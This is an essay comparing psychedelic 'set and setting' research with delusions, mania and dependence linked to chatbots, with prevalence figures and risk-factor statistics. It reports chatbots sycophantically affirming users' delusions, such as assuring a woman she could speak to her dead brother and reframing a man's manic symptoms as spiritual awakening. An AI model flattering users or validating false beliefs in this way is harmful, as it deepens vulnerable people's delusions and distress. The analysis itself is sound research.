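# Set and Setting and Chatbot Harm: Does the Psychedelic Model of Bad Trips Explain Who Is Harmed?

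## Set and setting, and harm linked to chatbots

Set and setting is a concept from research on psychedelics, drugs such as LSD, mescaline and psilocybin (the active compound in "magic mushrooms"). The idea is that a person's frame of mind (the "set") and surroundings (the "setting") shape a drug experience along with the drug itself. Researchers wanted to explain why one person can have one of the best days of their life on the same dose that leaves another certain for hours that they are going insane.

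Most people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT come to no obvious harm, but some have developed delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts during long conversations. Clinicians trying to explain the difference tend to point to the user's state of mind and the circumstances and intensity of use, which is close to the list that drug researchers drew up in the 1960s.

### Where the idea came from

Timothy Leary, the Harvard psychologist and LSD advocate, usually gets credit for the phrase "set and setting". Hartogsohn's history of the concept, *Constructing drug effects* (2017), traces it to a paper that Leary presented to the American Psychological Association in September 1961. In the versions that Leary and various co-authors published over the following years, set covers everything internal to the person: personality, preparation, intention, mood, expectations, fears and wishes. Setting covers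 the physical place, the people present, the emotional tone among them, and the surrounding culture, meaning what a society believes about the drug and the world. Leary's group held that set and setting determine the contents of a psychedelic experience more than anything else does.

They also applied the idea in their research. In *Reactions to psilocybin administered in a supportive environment*, Leary, Litwin and Metzner (1963) described giving psilocybin to 175 people of varied backgrounds outside the laboratory. They assessed 98 first experiences by questionnaire and studied the size and atmosphere of the group alongside the drug.

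The underlying observation dates back at least to 1845, when the French psychiatrist Jean-Joseph Moreau noted that identical doses of hashish could have quite different effects, and that a word or a glance could change the character of the user's illusions. By 1960, a dispute over LSD had made the point urgent. One camp of psychiatrists regarded the drug as a "psychotomimetic", an imitator of psychosis. They gave it to hospital patients who often had little choice in the matter, told them to expect a few hours of madness, and put them through batteries of tests under fluorescent lights. These sessions went badly, and the psychiatrists concluded that LSD produces anxiety. The other camp was made up of therapists, whose subjects were often students and professionals who had volunteered and prepared. These subjects lay on sofas listening to music, sometimes with friends nearby, and many asked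 to repeat the experience.

Hartogsohn argues that set and setting explain the contradiction. That is plausible, but the episode cannot show which factors mattered, because the two camps differed in who took the drug, what the researchers had told them and where they took it. A hospitalised patient and an eager student might have had different experiences even in the same room.

In 1959, the anthropologist Anthony Wallace argued that culture also shapes how people react to a drug. He compared white subjects who took mescaline in clinical trials with Native Americans who took peyote, a cactus containing mescaline, in religious ceremonies. The clinical subjects swung between depression, anxiety and euphoria, and some became suspicious, almost to the point of paranoia. The peyote users were mostly steady and reverent. Wallace attributed the difference to how each group's society understood hallucinations,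 which the white subjects' society saw as a symptom and the Native Americans' saw as possibly a valuable message.

### Drug, set and setting

In *Drug, Set, and Setting* (1984), the psychiatrist Norman Zinberg added "drug" to Leary's slogan of "set and setting" as a separate determinant. He wanted a scheme that would cover heroin and marijuana as well as psychedelics, and these substances affect the body differently. He defined drug as the pharmacological action of the substance, set as the person's attitude at the time of use, including personality structure, and setting as the influence of the physical and social surroundings.

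Leary wanted to know what makes a single session go well or badly, while Zinberg also asked why some people keep their drug use under control for years and others do not. Zinberg's book opens with Carl, a 26-year-old graduate student who had used heroin about once a month for six years, always in company, while working hard on a thesis and keeping up an active social life. Zinberg came to believe that understanding the people who had lost control required studying the many who had kept it. Chatbot use can go on for weeks or months, so it looks more like Carl's heroin use than like a single psychedelic session.

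Zinberg thought setting was the most neglected of the three determinants, and he relied on it most in his explanation. In his account, setting works through informal social controls. These consist of sanctions, which are shared rules about whether and how to use a drug ("Know your limit"), and rituals, which are the customary behaviour around its use. Studies of drinking in different cultures suggested several conditions that keep alcohol use in check, one of which is that "the sober or the less intoxicated" restrain those who have had too much. Modern psychedelic trials assign this role to monitors, who take no drug and stay with the volunteer for the whole session.

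Interest in set and setting faded in the 1970s, after governments banned psychedelics and clinical research largely stopped. It returned with the new wave of trials over the past two decades, as *Set and Setting in the Santo Daime* recounts. During this revival, Hartogsohn, a scholar of science and technology at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, wrote a history of the concept and extended the concept with the term "collective set and setting". The idea is that a society determines in advance which expectations and surroundings its members are likely to have. For example, bad LSD trips became more common in the late 1960s, and the sociologist Richard Bunce later suggested that frightening publicity about the drug had helped cause them.

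### The claim that psychedelics amplify

Many researchers hold that psychedelics magnify whatever the person and the surroundings already supply. *Back from the rabbit hole* (Greń, Tylš and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for therapists, uses the established term "non-specific amplifiers" for the drugs. On this view, LSD has little content of its own and intensifies grief, curiosity or dread that was already there, so nobody can predict the outcome from the drug alone.

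*Prediction of Psilocybin Response in Healthy Volunteers* points out that mood and company also influence the effects of alcohol and nicotine, but it sets hallucinogens apart as drugs that amplify those influences. This is a stronger claim than saying that mood and company matter. Suppose an anxious person feels somewhat worse than a calm one on an ordinary afternoon. If a drug adds the same amount of fear to both, the gap between them stays the same. The drug amplifies the difference only if the gap widens.

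The claim that a drug amplifies a person's existing state is hard to test, because after a bad trip one can nearly always find some earlier worry and say the drug magnified it. Testing it requires a record of the person's state beforehand, and the same is true for chatbots. If chatbots are also amplifiers, a user who brings no odd belief and no particular distress should have little to fear from them. The amplifier explanation is at best incomplete if chatbots can create a false belief in someone who had no leaning towards it.

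### The warning about chatbots, and the cases

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* summarises the proposed mechanism as "cognitive dissonance" between the chatbot seeming alive and the user knowing it is a machine. Østergaard also wrote in the editorial that the hidden workings of such systems leave plenty of room for paranoid speculation.

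Østergaard presented the idea as a hypothesis. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard traces the worry to a "gut feeling" the psychiatrist had after trying the programs. Østergaard is now "quite certain" that chatbots can cause such delusions, but calls that personal opinion uninteresting until somebody has tested it.

By 2025 there were cases to discuss, and Østergaard (2025) returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe several cases in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. One man asked ChatGPT for help with his son's school assignment and, three weeks later, was convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and he stopped sleeping and eating properly.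 This is a typical delusional spiral, a long run of conversations in which a false belief grows firmer and more elaborate. In another case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, so even this well-documented case has several possible causes.

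Journalists and many clinicians speak of "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual lists it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, a viewpoint article, uses the phrase "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and makes no causal claims. Even as a description, the phrase doesn't fit well. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the accounts feature delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking, which are also central to psychotic illness. The phrase also leaves out dependence and self-harm. A more useful term is "chatbot-linked harm", which covers delusions, mania, self-harm, dependence or lasting distress that arise or worsen during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

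### Earlier comparisons between drugs and digital media

People have compared computers with drugs for decades. By the 1990s Leary, who had popularised set and setting, was announcing that "computers are the new LSD" (Hartogsohn, 2023, *Cyberdelics in context*). Later comparisons were more negative, and commentators began to write of "digital heroin" and "electronic cocaine".

Hartogsohn and Vudka (2023), in *Technology and addiction*, took up those narcotic comparisons, asking how far heavy smartphone use resembles drug addiction and what a society might learn from drugs about escaping it. The article lists "set and setting" among its keywords, but it is about smartphones and dependence, and it first appeared online in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Although it is a precedent for learning about media from drug research, it does not explain why a chatbot user becomes deluded.

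*Cyberdelics in context* applies set and setting to digital technology more directly. Hartogsohn describes psychedelics as non-specific, but adds that digital "drugs" are deliberately designed and therefore have much more specific effects. This complicates the comparison with chatbots, which a company can tune to be agreeable.

*Navigating intensive altered states of consciousness* (Dahan, 2023) also extends the concept to childbirth, an experience that involves no drug or device, and first argues that the extension is justified. Dahan argues that birth and psychedelic experiences both alter consciousness, have an intense inner dynamic, involve feedback loops, and can turn out either wonderful or traumatic. Dahan suggests that marathons and meditation seldom traumatise people because they can stop at will, whereas a woman in labour and a person on LSD cannot. A chatbot user can close the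 window at any time, at least in principle, so chatbot use is closer to running a marathon in this respect. Hartogsohn worries more generally that a concept stretched to cover all human experience may stop explaining anything.

Olisaeloka and colleagues come closest to a set-and-setting account of chatbots, though they do not use the term. They treat chatbot-linked delusions as an interaction between person, platform and context. Their diagram starts with vulnerabilities: loneliness, stress, mental illness, substance use and a poor understanding of how AI works. These can lead a person to spend long hours with the chatbot, confide in it and treat it as if it were human. The risk also depends on the software, chiefly its tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy) and to state falsehoods confidently. Under these combined influences, the person fixates on a theme, reads deep meaning into neutral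 events and gradually abandons ordinary standards of evidence, until delusions form. The diagram then loops back to the start, because a deluded person tends to withdraw from others and rely on the chatbot even more.

The mechanism Olisaeloka and colleagues propose clearly overlaps with Zinberg's account, but they do not draw on psychedelic research. They call the mechanism "provisional" and collected no data to test it. Their diagram has no effect sizes on its arrows, so a clinician cannot use it to judge whether loneliness matters more than hours of use, or whether either matters much. They also acknowledge that an illness already under way may drive the heavy use, rather than the reverse. Much of the early literature was similarly conceptual. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested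 chatbots on invented patients.

### From drug to chatbot

Put in Zinberg's terms, with the sober monitor as a separate line, the comparison comes out like this.

| In the psychedelic model | For chatbots | If the model carries over, harm is likelier among |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | The chatbot and the amount of use | Heavy users, and users of certain chatbots |
| Set | The user's state and beliefs, including any history of mental illness | People who arrive distressed, unwell or convinced that the chatbot has special insight |
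| Setting | The circumstances of use | People who use it alone, late at night or in the middle of a crisis |
| Sober monitor | Someone outside the conversation who can check what it is doing to the user | People who have nobody in that position |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. "Sober" needs the most translation, since the outsider may well use chatbots too and only has to be outside this particular conversation. Dose is a harder case because someone who takes LSD settles the dose before feeling anything, whereas a chatbot user decides from hour to hour whether to go on, and may go on because a delusion has already taken hold. A large "dose" can therefore be a symptom of the delusion. Chatbots also differ from drugs in that they reply to what the user says.

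The chatbot may not correspond to the drug in this comparison. The viewpoint article on "AI psychosis" calls chatbots "contextual modifiers", which would make them part of the setting. *Virtual Daime*, a study of ayahuasca rituals that moved online, likewise treats digital media as altering a drug user's set and setting. One patient's history fits that reading. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who turned to a chatbot for "integration", the work of making sense of a psychedelic experience afterwards. Over a long and highly personal exchange, its replies recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI. He had taken an actual drug, and the chatbot had replaced the friend or therapist who might have talked him down.

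## What counts as harm in each case, and how common it is

People use "bad trip" for at least three outcomes, which range from an hour of panic to a breakdown that lasts years. A challenging experience is fear, grief, paranoia or a sense of going insane while the drug is acting. Extended difficulties are problems that a person attributes to a psychedelic and that last more than a day after it wears off, such as anxiety or a feeling that the world is not real. Psychosis and mania are psychiatric conditions that a doctor can diagnose whether or not the patient has ever taken a drug. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Mania involves grandiose ideas, extra energy, less need for sleep and sometimes delusions.

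A few people have all three after one dose, but the outcomes differ so much in frequency that the rate of one is a poor guide to the rate of another.

### Challenging experiences

In *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*, Carbonaro, Bradstreet and colleagues (2016) asked 1,993 people about their worst bad trip on mushrooms. About 39% ranked it among the five most difficult experiences of their lives, including 11% who ranked it as the most difficult. About 11% put themselves or someone else at risk of physical harm during the trip, and 2.7% got help at a hospital.

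The survey was open only to people who had had a bad trip, so these figures are not the risks of taking mushrooms. It was a case-only sample, with no unharmed users for comparison, and each person described the worst of typically six to ten occasions. There is also a bias toward understating harm. Carbonaro and colleagues recruited mainly through websites for people interested in hallucinogens, and someone whose life had fallen apart after a trip may well have stopped visiting those sites.

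Researchers at Johns Hopkins University used the same answers to build a standard measure, described in *The Challenging Experience Questionnaire* (Barrett and Bradstreet, 2016). They started with 64 questions about plainly unpleasant experiences, taken from three older questionnaires. They sorted the questions into groups using factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, and dropped those that fitted poorly. The finished questionnaire has 26 items, each rated from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extreme), in seven scales: fear, grief, physical distress, insanity, isolation, death and paranoia. Physical distress covers symptoms such as a pounding heart and trembling, and the death scale covers feeling dead or dying. Barrett and Bradstreet added the two-item paranoia scale by hand because clinical reports mention paranoia so often, although the factor analysis had not produced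 it as a separate group. They describe this scale as a crude measure. The seven scales also fitted the answers from a second sample of 981 people.

The insanity scale matters most for the comparison with chatbots. Its three items are a fear of losing one's mind, a change in one's sense of sanity, and a fear that the state will last forever. Someone with a high score therefore suspects that something has gone wrong with their mind. Barrett and Bradstreet left out every question from an older scale of mystical experience, and no item on any scale is about elation, grandiose ideas or unusual certainty. Someone blissfully convinced that they had been chosen to save the world could therefore score close to zero.

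People can also score high without being harmed. In the mushroom survey, 84% of people said they had benefited from the difficult parts of the trip. 76% said the experience had left them with greater well-being, and 8% said it had left them with less.

Among people who had struggled for equally long, those who found the trip harder tended to report a larger gain in well-being, but at the same level of difficulty, longer struggles tended to go with smaller gains. On a well-being scale from −3 to +3, the regression coefficients were +0.16 for difficulty and −0.25 for duration. A short, intense struggle may therefore do less lasting damage than a long, moderate one, though difficulty and duration together accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. People were also recalling a trip from 6.5 years earlier on average, and anyone who was still unhappy may have remembered the struggle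 as longer than it was.

A small clinical trial also found little connection between a hard session and a bad outcome. Shnayder, Agin-Liebes and colleagues (2026), in *Mystical but not challenging experiences predict symptom improvement after psilocybin*, analysed data from 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients' scores on the Challenging Experience Questionnaire had almost no correlation with their symptoms a week later (−0.007) and only a weak, non-significant correlation at twelve weeks (−0.155). A trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect. Shnayder and colleagues also point out that the questionnaire measures whether difficult material came up, but not whether the person worked through it.

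### Difficulties that outlast the drug

In laboratory studies of psychedelics, fear is common but lasting symptoms are rare. *Ethical Issues Regarding Nonsubjective Psychedelics as Standard of Care* (Yaden, Earp and Griffiths, 2022) cites studies of first-time users in which 31% of volunteers felt strong or extreme fear at some point and 11% had sustained anxiety or struggle. Symptoms lingered after the session in only about 1% of volunteers at each of two laboratories. Carbonaro and colleagues report that one of the three cases at Johns Hopkins turned out to be an overactive thyroid, so even that figure may be too high.

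These volunteers had passed a psychiatric screening and had a monitor beside them. The figures are higher outside the laboratory. Among the 1,339 people in the mushroom survey whose bad trip had happened more than a year earlier, 24% reported fear, depression or similar symptoms that lasted at least a week, and 10% had symptoms for a year or more. Roughly 100 people (7.6%) sought professional treatment for their symptoms, and 28 of them said they had never had such symptoms or treatment before.

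The Global Psychedelic Survey 2025, conducted online in 19 languages, was open to anyone aged 21 or over who had ever taken a psychedelic, whether or not they had had a bad trip. Robinson, Luke and colleagues (2026), in *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences*, found that 48.3% of respondents had had at least one difficulty lasting more than a day, and 9.9% had had one lasting more than a year. The most common difficulties were existential struggle, depression and derealisation (the sense that one's surroundings are unreal). The question covered a person's whole history with psychedelics, so someone who had taken LSD fifty times and slept badly for two nights after one trip would count towards the 48.3%.

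The more useful number is the 547 people, about 8% of the sample, who had a difficulty for over a month and also reported disruption to their daily lives. The threshold for disruption was fairly low, an average rating of "somewhat". The paper is careless with its figures. Its conclusion puts the share at about 6%, but 547 is about 8% of either sample size it gives, 6,476 in most places and 6,746 in one. The larger size is probably a slip, because the two groups in the paper's comparisons, of 547 and 5,929 people, add up to 6,476.

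A bigger problem is that people who had had a memorable trip, good or bad, had more reason to take part. Robinson and colleagues recruited participants through newsletters, social media, advertisements and organisations in the psychedelic world. Only 71% of those who took the survey completed the questions about difficulties. Surveys with other designs have produced quite different results. In a representative sample of American adults, Simonsson and colleagues found that about 9% of people who had used classic psychedelics had had trouble functioning for more than a day. In the Global Drug Survey 2021, which covered only the previous twelve months, 77.6% of psilocybin users reported no adverse effects, according to the review *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* (2026).

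Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, surveyed people before and after a planned psilocybin trip, which avoided relying on memories of trips long past. About 11% reported lasting negative effects after two to four weeks, and 7% after two to three months. However, only 657 of the 2,833 people who completed the first survey were still answering at the end, and those who dropped out may have fared better or worse than the rest. It seems reasonable to guess that between 5% and 10% of users ever have a difficulty that lasts for weeks and matters to them.

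### Psychosis and mania after psychedelics

Surveys are a poor way to count the most serious outcome. The Global Psychedelic Survey gave respondents a list of eleven difficulties that didn't include delusions or mania, so someone who had come to believe they were a prophet could have ticked "sleep problems" or nothing.

In the mushroom survey, Carbonaro and colleagues found three people whose lasting psychotic symptoms had apparently begun with the bad trip. All were men aged 18 to 21 at the time, and none reported earlier psychotic symptoms. One heard voices and felt paranoid. Another had disturbing visual hallucinations and was later diagnosed with schizophrenia. The third described paranoia, confusion and severe withdrawal, and had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often first appear around that age, so some of these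 men might have fallen ill without the mushrooms. Testing that would require cohort studies that follow users and non-users over years, rather than a survey of this kind.

The same survey shows how hard it is to add up serious outcomes. Its written comments described five cases in which suicidal thoughts or behaviour got worse after the trip, including three suicide attempts, and six in which existing suicidal thoughts went away.

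### What happens to chatbot users

Research on bad trips began with unpleasant sessions and later extended to rare, severe cases, whereas research on chatbot harm began with the severe cases. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues gathered news articles from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases of chatbot-related psychosis in detail. Sapatkin (2025) summarises their findings in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*. Some users believed that they were having a spiritual awakening, were on a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Others thought that they were talking to a sentient or godlike AI, and others took the chatbot's replies for genuine love. Several had started by using the chatbot for everyday tasks, come to trust it, and moved on to personal and philosophical questions.

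Morrin said that the cases showed clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a longer-term illness such as schizophrenia. Olisaeloka and colleagues noted the same in their own collection of cases. If this is right, many of these users have something narrower than schizophrenia, closer to a single false belief that dominates a person's life. The evidence is thin, though, because reporters do not conduct psychiatric examinations, and a hallucination that nobody asked about would not appear in a newspaper. Reporters also choose striking stories. Morrin and colleagues accept that they could not tell which of the 17 had been at risk of psychosis beforehand.

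Some cases are less dramatic than a messianic mission. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who was left waiting for a promised soulmate.

### How many users are in trouble

The most widely quoted numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two percentages came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one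 million users in mental distress*.

These are counts of worrying conversations, and several steps separate a worrying conversation from harm done by a chatbot. The first difficulty is false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some of them to catch a useful share of such conversations, as in testing for a rare disease. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 in every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the detection system catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would then flag about 590 users per million, or 0.059%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, but about 500 of them (85%) would be neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI has not said what its error rates are, so the true number could be well below its estimate. It could also be above it, because the system may miss a user who calmly discusses a formula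 they think will change the world.

Even a correct flag does not show that ChatGPT caused the crisis. Among 800 million people, some would be psychotic, manic or suicidal in any given week if chatbots did not exist, and a person may turn to ChatGPT because they are in crisis. To show that ChatGPT adds to the problem, OpenAI would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or follow the same users over time, and a weekly estimate involves neither. Multiplying that estimate by 52 would not give a yearly figure, because the same people may be counted in more than one week. OpenAI also warns that its methods are changing and that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

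Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the notes of 215,712 mental-health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, then read the matching notes of patients diagnosed with psychosis. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?") (Lee, 2026) reports that they judged chatbot use to have made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had magnified distorted thinking that was already there, which fits the idea of an amplifier. In three, it had apparently set off symptoms in someone who had none. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis.

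This is better evidence than a flagged message because a clinician had seen each patient. It is probably an undercount, since doctors who never ask about chatbots will not record anything about them. The 0.013% is a share of all mental-health patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, so it does not measure the risk of using one.

| Source | Outcome | People surveyed or screened | Share |
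|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Disruptive difficulty for over a month, at any time in life | Self-selected psychedelic users | About 8% |
| Carbonaro and colleagues | Start of lasting psychotic symptoms | People who had had a bad trip on mushrooms | 0.15% (3 people) |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in one week | 0.07% |
| Lee | Psychosis that chatbot use had made worse | Mental-health patients at one medical centre | 0.013% (28 people) |

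Each row measures something different in a different group over a different length of time, so the last column can't be used to conclude that psychedelics are far more dangerous than chatbots. Based on these figures, severe outcomes appear to be uncommon in both cases, and a small study of either is likely to miss them.

### Terror and elation

People also experience the two kinds of harm differently. They usually want a bad trip to end. In the mushroom survey, 91% had tried to stop the experience, 69% by trying to calm their minds and 63% by moving somewhere else. Others asked a friend for help. They also knew that the mushrooms they had eaten were the cause, and most could expect to feel normal again by the next day.

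A delusional spiral can feel like the best thing that has ever happened to the user. The man who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula had no reason to calm himself down or ask for help, because he thought his work was brilliant. He had taken no drug that could explain his state or wear off. At the height of the spiral, he might have reported less distress on the Challenging Experience Questionnaire than a volunteer who cried for twenty minutes during a psilocybin session.

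The contrast is not absolute, because chatbot users can also be terrified and psychedelics can also fill people with conviction. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The usual measure of mystical experience includes "noetic quality", the sense of having grasped a deep truth, and about a fifth of the people in the mushroom survey met the criteria for a complete mystical experience during their worst trip. In the Global Psychedelic Survey, more than 40% of those asked said they had met an "entity", an apparently independent being without a body, while on a psychedelic. This resembles the belief that a conscious being is speaking through a chatbot. Psychedelic researchers tend to record such experiences as mystical or meaningful, so these experiences rarely appear in the figures on bad trips.

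One person's account shows how hard it can be to tell the categories apart. In the comments on an online essay about strange chatbot personas, a reader described going through "ChatGPT psychosis" from April to about late June. The reader wrote that it was "like being high on psychedelics", but while sober. Colours looked more vivid, the reader had less appetite and more energy, and the chatbot seemed to have a direct connection to the reader's brain. The reader thought this was more like a long trance than psychosis. Another commenter replied that the symptoms were textbook mania and that the reader should see a psychologist.

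The reply is more convincing. Grandiose delusions and extra energy are standard signs of mania, and a state that lasts for weeks, through sleep, resembles a manic episode more than the effects of a drug that wears off within a day. Work had also left the writer short of sleep, which can help bring on mania. But the two were strangers discussing events that one of them was recalling afterwards, and neither had examined a patient. Their exchange shows that a chatbot user can find the comparison with psychedelics natural, but it is not evidence that the two states have the same cause.

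### The fair comparison

Delusional spirals and mania in chatbot users are best compared with psychosis or mania that follows psychedelic use. In both cases the person comes to hold false beliefs that outlast the session and may not recognise that anything is wrong. A challenging experience, which is what most people mean by a bad trip, is a poor match because it is usually brief, frightening and obvious to the person having it.

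Other kinds of chatbot-linked harm need different comparisons. For a user who is left anxious or low for weeks, the natural comparison is with extended difficulties after psychedelic use. Dependence on a chatbot has no good counterpart among psychedelic harms, since psilocybin does not lead to compulsive drug-seeking, and Zinberg's heroin users are a closer model.

The relevance of the psychedelic evidence depends on which outcome counts as harm. Much of the research on set and setting measures fear and distress during the session, because those are common enough to study in a few dozen volunteers. Even if a pleasant room and a trusted companion halved the number of people who panic on psilocybin, they might not stop anyone from coming to believe, happily and with growing confidence, that they had been chosen to save the world.

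## How to tell whether a factor decides who is harmed

Suppose researchers agree to study one harm, such as a delusion that lasts for weeks, and find that many of the people who suffer it have a history of mental illness. One possible reason is that people with such a history develop delusions more often than others whether or not they take LSD or talk to a chatbot, which would make the history a risk factor. Another is that the drug or chatbot harms them more than it harms other people, which would make the history a moderator, something that changes how much harm a given exposure does.

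The idea of set and setting is mainly a claim about moderators, namely that the same dose does different things to different people.

### Risk factors and moderators

Statisticians separate the two with a model that contains the exposure, the factor and their product:

risk = a + uE + vF + w(E × F)

Here E is 1 for people who use a chatbot and 0 for people who do not, and F is 1 for people with a psychiatric history and 0 for everyone else. The risk for a non-user with no history is a. Use adds u to the risk of someone without a history, and a history adds v to the risk of a non-user. For people with both, the risk changes by a further w. History is a risk factor if v is above zero, and it is a moderator if w is not zero. When psychedelic researchers report an "interaction" between drug use and family history, they mean that they found a nonzero w.

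Some invented figures, in cases per 100,000 people, show how this works.

| | Non-users | Users | Added cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Psychiatric history | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2 |

In the model above, a is 10, u is 10, v is 90 and w is 90, so history is a moderator. But a model that multiplies risks instead of adding them can also produce these figures. It starts at 10, doubles the risk for users, and multiplies it by ten for people with a history. This gives all four risks exactly without a product term, so history is not a moderator on this scale.

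Both answers are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The number of added cases is more useful for deciding whom to protect, because keeping 100,000 people with a history away from chatbots would prevent 100 cases, compared with 10 for the same number of people without one. Someone who suspects that chatbots affect everybody through the same process may be more interested in the constant ratio. The claim that psychedelics or chatbots are amplifiers is ambiguous in the same way, because in the table the gap between people with and without a history widens from 90 cases to 180, while the ratio between them stays at ten.

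A factor can also be a strong risk factor without increasing the number of cases that chatbot use adds. If the 200 in the table were 110, use would add ten cases in each group. People with a history would still make up a large share of the users who fall ill, because they fall ill more often even without the chatbot.

### What a sample of harmed people can show

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from case-only samples, which include only users who were harmed. Such a sample cannot show by itself that a factor raises the risk, because the factor may be equally common among users who were not harmed. But if another source shows how common the factor is among unharmed users, we can estimate how strongly it is associated with harm.

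Call the share of harmed users who have the factor h, and the share of all users who have it b. If n out of N users come to harm, the risk for people with the factor is hn/bN, and the risk for people without it is (1 − h)n/(1 − b)N. Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk:

relative risk = [h/(1 − h)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Both n and N cancel out, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how common the harm is. But the sample must resemble harmed users in general, and h and b must use the same definition of the factor.

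The best-known figure of this kind comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and their families. According to the Guardian, over 60% of the people who approached it had no history of mental illness. That figure alone doesn't show whether a history matters. If 60% had no history, h is 0.4, and the relative risk depends on b. If 20% of all users have a history, people with one are about 2.7 times as likely to come to harm as people without. If 40% do, the relative risk is 1, so a history makes no difference. Both values of b are plausible, because b depends on what counts as a history, and far fewer people are in treatment at any moment than have ever had a bout of depression or anxiety.

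The 60% could also include people who were never harmed, because it is a percentage "of members". Michigan Public (2026) reported that the support group had around 200 members, some of whom were friends and relatives of the people affected.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. It analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People who had been harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Of the 95 people writing about themselves, 52 (54.7%) had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Across all 185 reports, 32.4% mentioned one, which seems to agree with the Guardian's figure. But the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and only eight of those 90 reports mentioned one.

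In the half of the data where the figure is meaningful, most people had a history. Pooling the two forms leaves 67.6% with no recorded diagnosis, which may be how the group arrived at "over 60%".

| Share of harmed users with a history | Relative risk if 20% of all users have one | Relative risk if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4% (all 185 reports) | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 40% (from the Guardian's figure) | 2.7 | 1.0 |
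| 54.7% (first-hand reports) | 4.8 | 1.8 |

These results range from a history slightly lowering the risk to raising it almost fivefold, even though what happened to people is the same in each. The first-hand figure is the best of the three, but it may not hold for the most serious cases, because the clinicians who coded the reports found clear delusions in 48.4% of the first-hand accounts and 62.2% of the others.

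The definition of the factor matters just as much. A factor can be absent from more than nine cases in ten and still be a serious danger to the people who have it. Only eight of the 95 first-hand reports (8.4%) mentioned a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That is far lower than 54.7%, but psychotic disorders are rare. If 1% of all users had one, the relative risk would be about 9, and if 3% did, it would be about 3.

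The sample may also under-represent people with a history of mental illness. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how Etienne Brisson started the group after a relative with no such history was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, convinced that a chatbot was sentient. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about such experiences, mostly on Reddit, and staff and volunteers still search online forums for cases. People who have had several psychotic episodes may see the latest one as another relapse and never post about the chatbot, while someone who has never been ill has more reason to look for an outside cause. If harmed people with a history were half as likely to come forward as those without, every relative risk in the table above should be doubled.

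Even a perfect sample and an exact value of b would only show that history is a risk factor among users. In the invented example, people with a history have ten times the risk of people without one, among both users and non-users. To find out what the chatbot adds, researchers also have to study people who do not use one.

### The same test for psychedelics

One figure from the psychedelic literature seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bremler, Katati and colleagues (2023), in *Case analysis of long-term negative psychological responses to psychedelics*, advertised on social media for people who had psychological problems for more than 72 hours after taking a psychedelic or MDMA (ecstasy). Thirty-two people completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed 15 of the more severe cases. Thirteen of the 15 (87%) had a personal or family history of mental health problems.

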